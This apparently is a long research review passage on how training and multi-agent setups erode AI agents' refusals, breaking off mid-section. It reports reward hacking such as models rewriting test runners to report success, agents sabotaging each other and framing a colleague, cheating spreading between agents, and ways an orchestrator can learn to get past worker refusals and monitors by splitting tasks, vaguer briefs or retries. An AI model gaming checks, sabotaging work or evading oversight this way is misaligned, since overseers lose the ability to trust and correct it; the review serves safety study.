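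The results of Cho and colleagues and Yang and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that reinforcement learning had only a modest effect on written responses. Yang and colleagues found clearer damage in tool use, specifically in search queries. Cho and colleagues couldn't have detected that kind of damage because they tested single written answers.

Tools can weaken a model's refusals without any further training. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, sent harmful requests with images to 11 models, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The rate at which models failed to refuse was higher with tools for all 11, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 39.4% to 42.1% for Kimi K2.5, and from 30.6% to 41.0% for Kimi K2.6.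 *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that followed their rules in text broke them when they had tools, sometimes by devising workarounds over several steps.

Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool results pile up in the context and distract the model from the harmful request. Failures were more common after more tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that was going to comply anyway would also make more calls. Better evidence is that repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced the failure rate by 7.6% on average. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate hardly changed (34.0% and 34.2%), so calling tools seems to matter more than what they return.

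MATPO already puts the user's question in the worker's system prompt. Repeating the question just before the worker reports back might help preserve refusals, but nobody appears to have tested this in a team of agents.

### Safety training that lasted in agents

Plaut's own experiment does use tools, and it gives the most encouraging result for agents. It runs on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user asks the agent to free up disk space, and the safe response is to check before deleting anything important.

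Plaut expected helpfulness training to make four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters less safe, but the models were already unsafe because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them first to be safe on ToolEmu tasks, then to be helpful. Both stages used direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two stored attempts without generating new ones during training.

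On average, 84% of the safety gain survived the helpfulness training. Plaut measures this as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

For example, if a model scored 1.0 with helpfulness training alone and 2.5 with safety training alone, a model with both would score about 2.26.

The training that lasted used the same kind of task and tools that the models met later. The safety training that the developers had given these models hardly showed up on ToolEmu, so the result is not evidence that inherited refusals last. This suggests giving workers additional safety training in the role they will play, rather than relying on what they learned as chat assistants.

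The result also fits poorly with the on-policy explanation. Plaut's stored attempts came from 27 models, so much of the data was off-policy, yet most of the safety gain survived. It may have survived because DPO kept pulling the model back towards its safety-trained version. Plaut hypothesises that safe and helpful behaviour overlap, so a model trained for safety may already be close to a good strategy for helpfulness. For example, an agent that gathers information and then offers the user clear options scores well on both safety and helpfulness. A worker asked to help with a crime has no such option, because helping more fully makes it less safe.

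### Learning to break rules that cost reward

An agent can also learn misconduct unrelated to harmful requests. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on workplace tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any honest approach. In one task, the agent completes jobs using its own computer and a fixed allowance of requests to an outside service. The software lets it exceed the allowance, and the extra requests raise its reward because they produce real work.

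Before training, the model broke the request limit and benefited from doing so in 6 of 48 attempts (12.5%). After training on the task reward alone, it did so in 34 of 48 (70.8%). The trained model also did more useful work when it was allowed to use the extra requests, so a developer who looked only at output would have thought it had improved. On a software-repair task, the trained model earned a higher reported score but repaired less.

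Shen also varied how many of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking. When a quarter of them did, the rate of profitable violations on the outside-service task reached 97.9% after 128 updates. A developer who filtered out most of the bad tasks might only delay the problem. But Shen designed these tasks to reward violations, so we can't infer from the figures how often ordinary training does.

Subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule eliminated profitable violations in the 48 attempts and kept about four-fifths of the improvement in permitted work. The agent still broke rules in 8.3% of attempts, but those violations earned no more than an honest approach could have. The penalty depends on software that can detect violations, and a breached request limit is easier to detect than a worker's decision to help with a harmful plan.

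All the tasks were legitimate, and the model should have carried them out within the rules, so its misconduct isn't a loss of refusal. A test made up of harmful requests could miss the change completely.

### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic taught models about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to their training, and then used reinforcement learning on its real coding environments. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' goals. This account of the study comes from two follow-up projects.

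According to the second of these projects, any of three remedies worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, or using inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation prompting presumably helps because a model with permission to cheat isn't learning to disobey.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In some runs, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers used about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. Most models learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways.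 In the worst run, the model misbehaved 14.8% of the time on average across six tests, mostly because of one test in which it framed a colleague 71% of the time. In the same series of runs, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than before.

Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks that allowed cheating, and both models learned to cheat without being told how. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks where the score was easy to manipulate, but rates of misalignment on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero. The one exception was the test of whether a model interferes with a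 monitor, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a new character. They also trained the same two models with supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, which did make them broadly misaligned. The models were therefore capable of broad misalignment, but this reinforcement learning didn't produce it.

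The models' earlier training may explain some of the difference. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic started from a model that had only been pretrained, and their own Olmo runs started either there or after basic instruction tuning. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS had already been through their developers' full training, which may have taught them to treat cheating on tests as separate from other wrongdoing. But GPT-OSS 20B still showed some misconduct in Golechha and colleagues' tests, so earlier training can't be the whole explanation. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce broad misconduct this way failed and went unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

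The narrower finding may matter more for workers. Kimi K2.5, the model behind Moonshot's swarm, learned to cheat on coding tasks without becoming generally malicious. A co-trained research worker could similarly learn to invent evidence when that raises the team's score, and still pass a general test of its character. Cheating can also spread between agents during a job, which the next section covers.

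### Differences that remain unexplained

Several of these studies changed more than one thing, so their disagreements are hard to settle. Hahm and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and agent tasks, while Cho and colleagues mostly used reinforcement learning and tasks without tools. We can't tell how much of the gap between their results comes from the training method rather than the tasks.

A better experiment would start with one instruction-tuned model and train copies of it on the same harmless agent tasks, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, until they performed equally well. The researchers would then test every copy on harmful requests in chat and with tools, with and without an instruction to act before answering. Shenfeld and colleagues did something close to this for general skills, but did not test refusals.

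It is also unclear why harmless reinforcement learning left refusals mostly intact in Cho and colleagues' models but weakened them in test-time training. The rewards and the prompts both differed. I think the instruction-following prompts are the more likely cause, since training on them rewards a model for doing what it is told. If so, developers should worry less about whether a dataset contains harmful requests than about whether it includes any requests the model has good reason to refuse.

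### From one agent to a co-trained team

No published study appears to compare workers' refusals before and after ordinary co-training on a team's task reward. Applying these results to workers is therefore an inference, which is stronger for some results than for others.

The findings on supervised fine-tuning apply most directly, because many teams are fine-tuned this way before reinforcement learning, as Wu and colleagues' model was. If supervised fine-tuning weakens refusals more than reinforcement learning does, much of the loss could happen before the developer decides whether to freeze the workers.

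The protection from on-policy training may be weaker in a team. A model trained alone mostly trains on requests its developers chose, and its caution keeps many harmful responses out of the training data. A co-trained worker, however, gets its briefs from an orchestrator that is also learning. If the orchestrator finds a wording that makes the worker more likely to comply, compliant responses that used to be rare will appear more often in the rollouts, and co-training can reinforce them.

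A second difference is shared credit. In Shen's experiment, the agent that broke the rule earned the extra reward. In a co-trained team where everyone gets the same advantage, a worker can get credit for another worker's violation, and a worker that breaks a rule can lose credit because a teammate failed. This makes the training signal noisier, which could slow the learning of misconduct but also make it harder to trace once it appears.

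Joint training doesn't have to make agents less safe. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains attackers and defenders together, so that the defenders practise against attacks that keep improving. The tests covered manipulated agents, corrupted messages and hijacked user instructions. The defenders became more robust, and their performance on ordinary tasks fell very little or improved. But this training is designed to make the defenders safer, whereas the co-training methods described earlier reward workers only for their own or the team's results.

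## What a frozen worker still refuses inside a system

A frozen worker's weights determine how likely it is to refuse a given input, but the inputs it receives depend on the orchestrator, the web pages it reads and the other agents in the system.

The share of harmful jobs that a worker refuses is

R = Σₓ d(x) r(x)

where x is everything in the worker's context, including the brief, d(x) is the share of harmful jobs that reach the worker in that form, and r(x) is the probability that it refuses them. Freezing keeps r fixed, but d can still change. Suppose a worker refuses 90% of briefs that reveal a harmful purpose and 10% of those that hide it. If four-fifths of the harmful jobs arrive with the purpose showing, it refuses 74% of them. If only one-fifth do, it refuses 26%, with exactly the same weights.

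An orchestrator could cause such a shift by learning to word its briefs differently, which the next section covers. Attackers, search results and other agents can also cause one, even if nobody trains the orchestrator.

### Harmless-looking parts of a harmful job

A worker can judge only the part of a job that it sees. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that a model's refusals may do little to prevent misuse when someone else divides the work. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied. On 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw, the capable model did the difficult, harmless part and the weaker model did the easy, harmful part. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither exceeded about 3% alone. The gain was smaller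 for Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus.

Claude's refusals were intact throughout, but the pair never needed Claude for the part it would have refused. Similarly, if one frozen worker in a mixed pool declines the openly harmful part, the orchestrator could give that part to a less cautious worker or do it itself.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful tasks involving databases, code repositories and messaging systems. Each agent first got each task whole, in one request. Another model then split the task into about six parts, which the researchers sent to the agent one at a time, clearing the conversation after each. This put the agent in much the same position as a series of workers with separate contexts.

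Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks came in parts, those six refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of tasks. They fully completed 43% to 68% of the divided tasks, compared with at most 3% of the whole ones. The seventh, a small coding model, refused few of the whole tasks.

Three safety classifiers, given each part separately, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and human checks of a sample mostly agreed, so the agents weren't overlooking obvious warnings. A worker that carries out such a part is arguably behaving correctly, because only the orchestrator has the information needed to refuse. A worker cautious enough to decline it would also decline a lot of ordinary work.

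No orchestrator had the chance to refuse in this test, because the model that split the tasks was following the researchers' instructions to hide their purpose. In an ordinary system, a harmful request first reaches the orchestrator, which may decline it. Kothamasu and colleagues also designed their tasks to divide cleanly. On an older set of tasks, three agents refused 7% to 24% of the time when the work came in parts. The results are therefore better evidence of what a frozen worker will do for an orchestrator that hides a task's purpose than of how often ordinary delegation leads to harm.

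Attackers have already used this approach. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code for a cyberattack that they divided into phases and smaller tasks. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic's monitoring failed when the attackers deliberately spread the harmful work across a system of agents.

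Dividing a task can also hide danger when nobody intends harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 computer tasks in which the user's request is innocent but carrying it out can cause harm. For example, a link may lead to a fake login page, or a document the user wants to forward may contain passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when it worked under a GPT-5 orchestrator. The rate was still about 91% with Sonnet in both roles, so using another company's model as the orchestrator doesn't explain the increase.

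These rates are high partly because a task counted as harmful if any of three attempts caused harm. Sonnet alone had 15 steps per task, while the worker in the team could take up to 25, five in each of the orchestrator's five turns, which might explain some of the difference. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the division of the task, and they found that Sonnet couldn't work out the user's original aim even from all the subtasks put together.

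*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. Suppose one worker can read a company's private files but can't send anything outside, and another can send messages but can't read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which combine to produce the forbidden third. It shows that testing each worker separately can't guarantee a safe system, however careful the tests are. It doesn't predict how often a real system will fail.

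### Material from searches

A research worker also reads whatever its searches return. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects refusals when the model's weights stay fixed. Their paper, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, appeared at NeurIPS as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*.

The study tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered the same harmful or biased requests without retrieval, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the open web. Some runs added safety instructions that told the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table shows the share of requests refused on SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful tasks. Its Wikipedia and web agents use the same software.

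| Model | No retrieval (%) | Wikipedia (%) | Open web (%) | Open web with safety instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 73 |

The average refusal rate falls from 84% without retrieval to 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with the open web. These figures look more like a single drop than the steady decline Yu and colleagues describe as agents gain wider access to sources. Each rate has a margin of error of 6 to 12 points, so most of the differences between Wikipedia and the web could be chance.

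Their other experiments fit this reading. A single Wikipedia document was enough to make Llama refuse less often, and more documents or repeated searches made little further difference. Better search results didn't make the agent less safe. Retrieval also left the safety scores for harmless requests almost unchanged. Among Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, larger models were generally safer, but all of them became less safe as agents.

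Safety instructions brought GPT-4o mini and Llama close to their original refusal rates but had no effect on Qwen or Mistral.

The cause of the drop is less clear. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may lead a model to treat the job as summarising information instead of judging a request. Or the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the models without retrieval also lacked the agent software and its instructions. As an earlier section described, showing a model its tools can make it refuse less often, even when it replies in words.

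*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the retrieved material from the way an agent uses it. The study pairs 320 harmful behaviours with 1,405 web pages, sorted by the position each page takes. Even pages that promote safety could lead agents to give less safe answers than they gave without retrieval. If so, removing dangerous pages from a worker's search results won't fully restore its refusals.

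Even a safety test that includes web search can go out of date, because the web changes. The same frozen worker, given the same brief next month, may retrieve different pages and respond differently.

### What other agents have done

Workers may also see the results of other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether this can lead workers to break rules. All the agents ran on released models with fixed weights, so any change in their behaviour had to come from what they read.

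Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

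The team instructions also influenced the agents by stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions and left the record empty, 4 of 68 cheated. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

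Rejecting a cheat made copying less common but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: labeling a cheat as accepted acts as permission, and the cheat itself shows workers how to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

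The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker causal evidence than the shared-record experiments, because Vaid chose where to put the original cheater but not which agents would later have cheating neighbours. Agents can also start cheating for other reasons. In a separate test, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record contained an unlabeled cheat, but 82% cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

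The choice of model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one company's models aren't better in every setting.

Vaid measured cheating, not willingness to help with harmful requests. Most of the experiments used one model, all used programming problems, and in most Vaid planted the first cheat. The workers in the research systems described earlier don't read each other's work directly. But an orchestrator can quote one worker's report in another's brief, and coding agents often share a repository, so a similar influence could reach a frozen worker.

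A worker can also influence the orchestrator. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested unmodified Claude Code and Codex with forged records supporting a wrong answer. It counted cases where the orchestrator answered correctly alone but gave the attacker's answer once the forged record reached it. Delegation over clean material caused no such errors, and adding a worker of the same tier didn't change the orchestrator's error rate. The study concludes that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. A developer who keeps an old or small worker frozen while improving the orchestrator could create this kind of weakness.

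In one test, Anthropic measured how well its models cope with false reports. Each model made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. If one frozen worker misses the danger in a brief, a second copy with a similar context may miss it too, so asking that copy to check the work adds less protection than asking a different model.

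Even without false reports or bad examples, conflicting instructions can lead to misconduct. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage the others' work, for example by disabling their accounts or killing their processes. In 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, the copies eventually agreed on a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An orchestrator that gives conflicting instructions to workers on a shared machine could create a similar conflict.

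### How Anthropic controlled a team of 1,000

In the thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could influence each other in several ways. According to Zhang, Peng and colleagues, the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and submitted their proofs to a shared code repository. The developers also told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear.

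The safety controls didn't depend on agents refusing bad instructions. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Anthropic says no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

A classifier that checks one command at a time could miss harm divided among several agents, just as a worker that sees only one part of a task could. To catch it, a monitor has to consider the agents' actions together. The proof checker also protected the team, because agents couldn't get false proofs past it as easily as Vaid's agents got cheats past a faulty test. That made the shared repository less likely to fill up with cheats.

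The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as Anthropic's earlier proof. This shows a large team can do difficult work under tight controls. But proving a theorem is harmless, so the run gives little evidence of whether the helpers would have refused a harmful brief.

### What freezing does guarantee

A frozen worker keeps its original refusals, which can give substantial protection against plainly harmful requests. Kothamasu and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested refused about 90% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole request. Ding and colleagues found that their agents caused much less harm when the instructions were openly malicious. If an orchestrator passes on a harmful request unchanged, a worker like these will usually refuse it.

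Safety tests of a frozen worker remain valid as long as its brief, system prompt, tools, search results and sampling settings stay the same. A developer who changes any of these needs new tests, even though the weights haven't changed. The tests also stop being valid if the developer later uses the orchestrator's updated weights for the workers, as Moonshot may do with Kimi.

More generally, the formula at the start of this section implies that a frozen worker's overall refusal rate can't fall below its rate on the input it refuses least often, however the mix of inputs changes. A developer can look for that input before training the orchestrator, and the result will still hold afterwards. But the lowest rate may be close to zero if the input is a harmless-looking part of a harmful job. Co-training can lower the refusal rate even on inputs the developer has already tested.

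A high refusal rate also protects less if the orchestrator can retry. A worker that refuses a brief 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten independent attempts. Freezing the worker keeps its refusal rate from falling, but the developer still has to limit how often the orchestrator can retry.

Freezing makes changes in behaviour easier to trace. If a frozen worker starts to comply more often under the same settings, the cause must be in its inputs, and the developer can find it by reading the logs. If a co-trained worker changes, the cause could be the briefs, the weights or both. To find out which, the developer would have to run the old briefs through the new checkpoint and the new briefs through the old one.

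A frozen worker also can't carry a bad habit from one job to the next in its weights. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Clearing the context removed most of this effect. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

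Co-training could make the effect last by reinforcing cheats that helped the team succeed. A later worker might then cheat in a new conversation without seeing another agent do it. Vaid didn't train any models and calls it an open problem whether accepted cheats that enter a training set cause lasting misconduct.

Restarting a frozen worker returns the model to its tested state. But the developer also has to remove the cheat from the shared files and notes, or the new worker may read it and copy it again.

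## What outcome rewards teach an orchestrator with frozen workers

An orchestrator in training keeps what it learns because its weights change, whereas a frozen worker loses what it has read when it is restarted. For the orchestrator, a frozen worker is part of the environment, like a search engine or a website. If the worker's refusals lower the reward, training makes the orchestrator more likely to do whatever avoids them. Freezing the worker prevents the reward from weakening its refusals directly, but the orchestrator can still learn to get around them.

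When a worker refuses a step, the orchestrator could reword the brief, divide the job into smaller parts that look harmless, choose a worker that refuses less often, or do the step itself. It can learn these responses just by trying different approaches and getting a higher score for some of them, without intending harm or knowing why the worker refused.

The system's design limits which of these the orchestrator can learn. *AOrchestra* describes systems whose orchestrator can act directly, but its own can only delegate or finish, so it always needs a worker that will comply. It chooses the instruction, context, tools and model for every subtask. The orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) can delegate the whole task, delegate part of it or do it alone. It writes its entire plan before any worker starts, so it can't respond to a refusal during an attempt. It could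 still learn from refusals over many attempts, because plans that led to them would score lower.

### Two wordings of the same brief

Suppose a company asks a system to check the company's website for security holes. The job is legitimate, but parts of it look suspicious. For one of those parts, the orchestrator can write either a direct brief or a vague one. The direct brief states the aim, which is to find ways to break in, and the worker declines it 40% of the time. The vague brief contains only an instruction to record how the login page responds to unusual input, and the worker declines it 10% of the time. If the worker accepts, the task succeeds and the reward is 1. Otherwise the reward is 0.

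Let p be the probability that the orchestrator writes the vague brief. The expected reward is then

0.6(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.6 + 0.3p

Training adjusts p through an underlying score, z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability:

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. At a learning rate of 1, each training step therefore changes z by

p(1 − p) × 0.3

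If the two briefs start out equally likely, p is 0.5 and z is 0. The first step adds 0.075 to z, which raises p to 0.519. To reach a p of 0.9, z has to rise to ln 9, or about 2.20. Treating the steps as continuous, the number needed is

(e^z + 2z − e^(−z)) / 0.3 = (9 + 4.39 − 0.11) / 0.3 ≈ 44

| Training steps | Vague briefs (%) | Briefs the worker declines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 12 | 70 | 19 |
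| 44 | 90 | 13 |
| about 360 | 99 | 10 |

The worker doesn't change at all. It would still decline 40% of direct briefs, but it rarely receives one.

These steps don't correspond to updates of a real model, which has billions of weights and a much lower learning rate. The number of steps also depends heavily on how often the orchestrator writes the vague brief at the start. If it does so only 1% of the time, it needs about 360 steps to reach 50% and about 405 to reach 90%. A developer who stopped watching early could miss the change.

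A penalty can remove the incentive. Suppose the developers consider the vague brief unsafe because it hides the purpose of the job from the worker, and they subtract c from the reward whenever the orchestrator uses it. Each step then changes z by

p(1 − p) × (0.3 − c)

When c is 0.3, the two briefs earn the same reward and p stops changing. If the developers add this penalty after step 44, the orchestrator will keep writing the vague brief 90% of the time, because the penalty doesn't undo what it has already learned. A penalty of 0.6 would bring p back to 0.5 in another 44 steps.

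This assumes that the developers detect every vague brief. If their monitor flags only half of them, c has to be 0.6 to cancel the incentive. If the monitor also flags a tenth of the direct briefs by mistake, c has to be 0.3 / (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.75. If it flags vague and direct briefs at the same rate, no penalty is large enough to cancel the incentive.

The required penalty also varies between tasks. If the worker always declines the direct brief, the vague one has an advantage of 0.9 instead of 0.3. When rewards range from 0 to 1, a penalty of 1 is enough for any task if detection is perfect. If the monitor is imperfect, the orchestrator may find a third wording that works just as well and goes undetected.

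### How much can training change around a fixed model?

The example assumes that training one model to write different text can substantially change the behavior of another model that reads it. There is good evidence for this, but it covers skill and style, not refusals.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small models to write advice for larger ones whose weights they couldn't change. The advisor reads the task, the larger model attempts it with the advice in its context, and GRPO updates the advisor based on the result. The larger model also receives the original task, so these advisors have less control than an orchestrator that writes the entire brief.

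On a test of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time on its own, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never been trained with that model. The test has only 25 cases, so the exact gains are uncertain. But Asawa and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini's score rose from 33.1 to 45.8 when translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material.

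They also compared advice with direct training. On the translation task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor, and 42.4 when they trained the larger model itself. The advisor therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training without changing the larger model's weights. If refusals responded to advice as strongly as translation did, freezing a worker would prevent only a minority of the change that direct training would cause. That assumption is very uncertain, because developers have trained refusals into the model, whereas the translation advice mostly supplied missing knowledge.

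Another experiment more closely resembles learning what a worker will accept, because the advisor had to discover each user's unstated preference, such as a favourite length for reviews, from scores alone. It earned an average reward of 0.94 out of 1 for length, and 99.6% of the reviews matched the user's preferred reading level. The advised model did better than one that had every user's preferences in its prompt. An orchestrator could similarly learn a worker's unstated limits from which briefs succeed.

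Training an advisor did not significantly improve results on standard mathematics problems, apparently because GPT-4o mini, the model being advised, already had all the knowledge the advisor could supply. Some refusals may be equally hard to change, because the orchestrator can't produce any wording that makes the worker comply.

Sakana AI's Conductor comes closer to a full orchestrator. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a worker to carry it out and a list of the earlier results the worker may see. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one, and 0 if software can't read the plan.

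After 200 updates, the system averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for the best single worker under the same limits on output and reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Conductor. It settled on the same mix of workers but scored lower on programming problems, which they attribute to the larger Conductor's better instructions. Since the workers and the mix were the same, the difference came from what the Conductors wrote, including how they divided the work.

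*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison part of training. Its orchestrator writes a specification that gives each worker a duty, a capacity level (how strong a model to use) and a list of the workers whose results it needs. The method changes one of these, runs the system again and compares the rewards. For example, it may replace a detailed duty with a generic one. If the edited version gets a higher reward, training makes the generic wording more likely. The update applies only to the words that differ, and it grows with the difference in reward, up to a limit.

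This gives more precise credit than GRPO, which rewards or penalises the whole specification. It could also teach evasion more efficiently. If a worker refused a duty that named its purpose and accepted the generic one, the orchestrator could learn from the comparison which words to drop. But the method could equally protect refusals if its reward included a reliable penalty for unsafe briefs. Chen and colleagues tested it on reasoning and coding, where such refusals are unlikely.

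### Choosing a different worker

An orchestrator with several workers can give a task to another worker instead of persuading a cautious one. During training, the Conductor narrowed its choices to the three strongest models in its pool. On some programming problems, GPT-5 broke the benchmark's strict formatting rules when assigned to check the final answer. The Conductor could succeed on these problems by assigning the check to a much smaller Qwen or DeepSeek model.

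In another version, the Conductor could look at a result and write a new plan. When GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly on that benchmark, the Conductor shifted work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these failures was a refusal. But the reward depends only on the format of the plan and the final answer, so it would discourage using a worker that failed by refusing as much as one that failed by breaking the format.

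A reward for low cost could add to the pressure. E³-Orch, for example, gives a higher reward to decisions that cost less than their alternatives. If a cautious worker refuses and the orchestrator has to start another round, the choice of that worker becomes more expensive, even if the task eventually succeeds. Liu and colleagues give the orchestrator a profile of each worker. A developer could include safety test results in these profiles, but the orchestrator would have no incentive to choose a safer worker unless the reward also favored safety.

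*PhoneHarness* (2026) tested two orchestrators, each with two different workers that operate a phone's screen, on tasks involving dangerous actions. With DeepSeek V4 as the orchestrator, the system refused 80.0% of the actions with one worker and 86.7% with the other. With HY3-preview, it refused 90.0% with either. These results suggest that a cautious orchestrator can make the choice of worker less important, but the percentages would fit a test of 30 tasks, in which case only three tasks separate the best pair from the worst.

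Orchestrators also delegate the same task more than once. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined what they do after a worker answers a factual question. GPT-5 repeated the task in up to 54% of cases on one dataset. Across all models and datasets, the rate was 6.6% for facts from before the models' training cutoff and 8.6% for later ones. Orchestrators often repeated a task even when the first answer was correct. The study didn't look at refusals, but some workers that refuse a task the first time will agree the second time. If an orchestrator already repeats tasks this often, reinforcement learning will have many retries to reward.

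### Searching for better systems without training any weights

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, measured safety while optimising the scaffold around a fixed model instead of training an orchestrator. A scaffold is the program that sets how many times to call a model, what prompts to use and how to combine the answers. In each round of the search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new scaffolds by changing or combining the best earlier ones. The search ran in three modes, which rewarded ability alone, ability and safety, or ability and harm.

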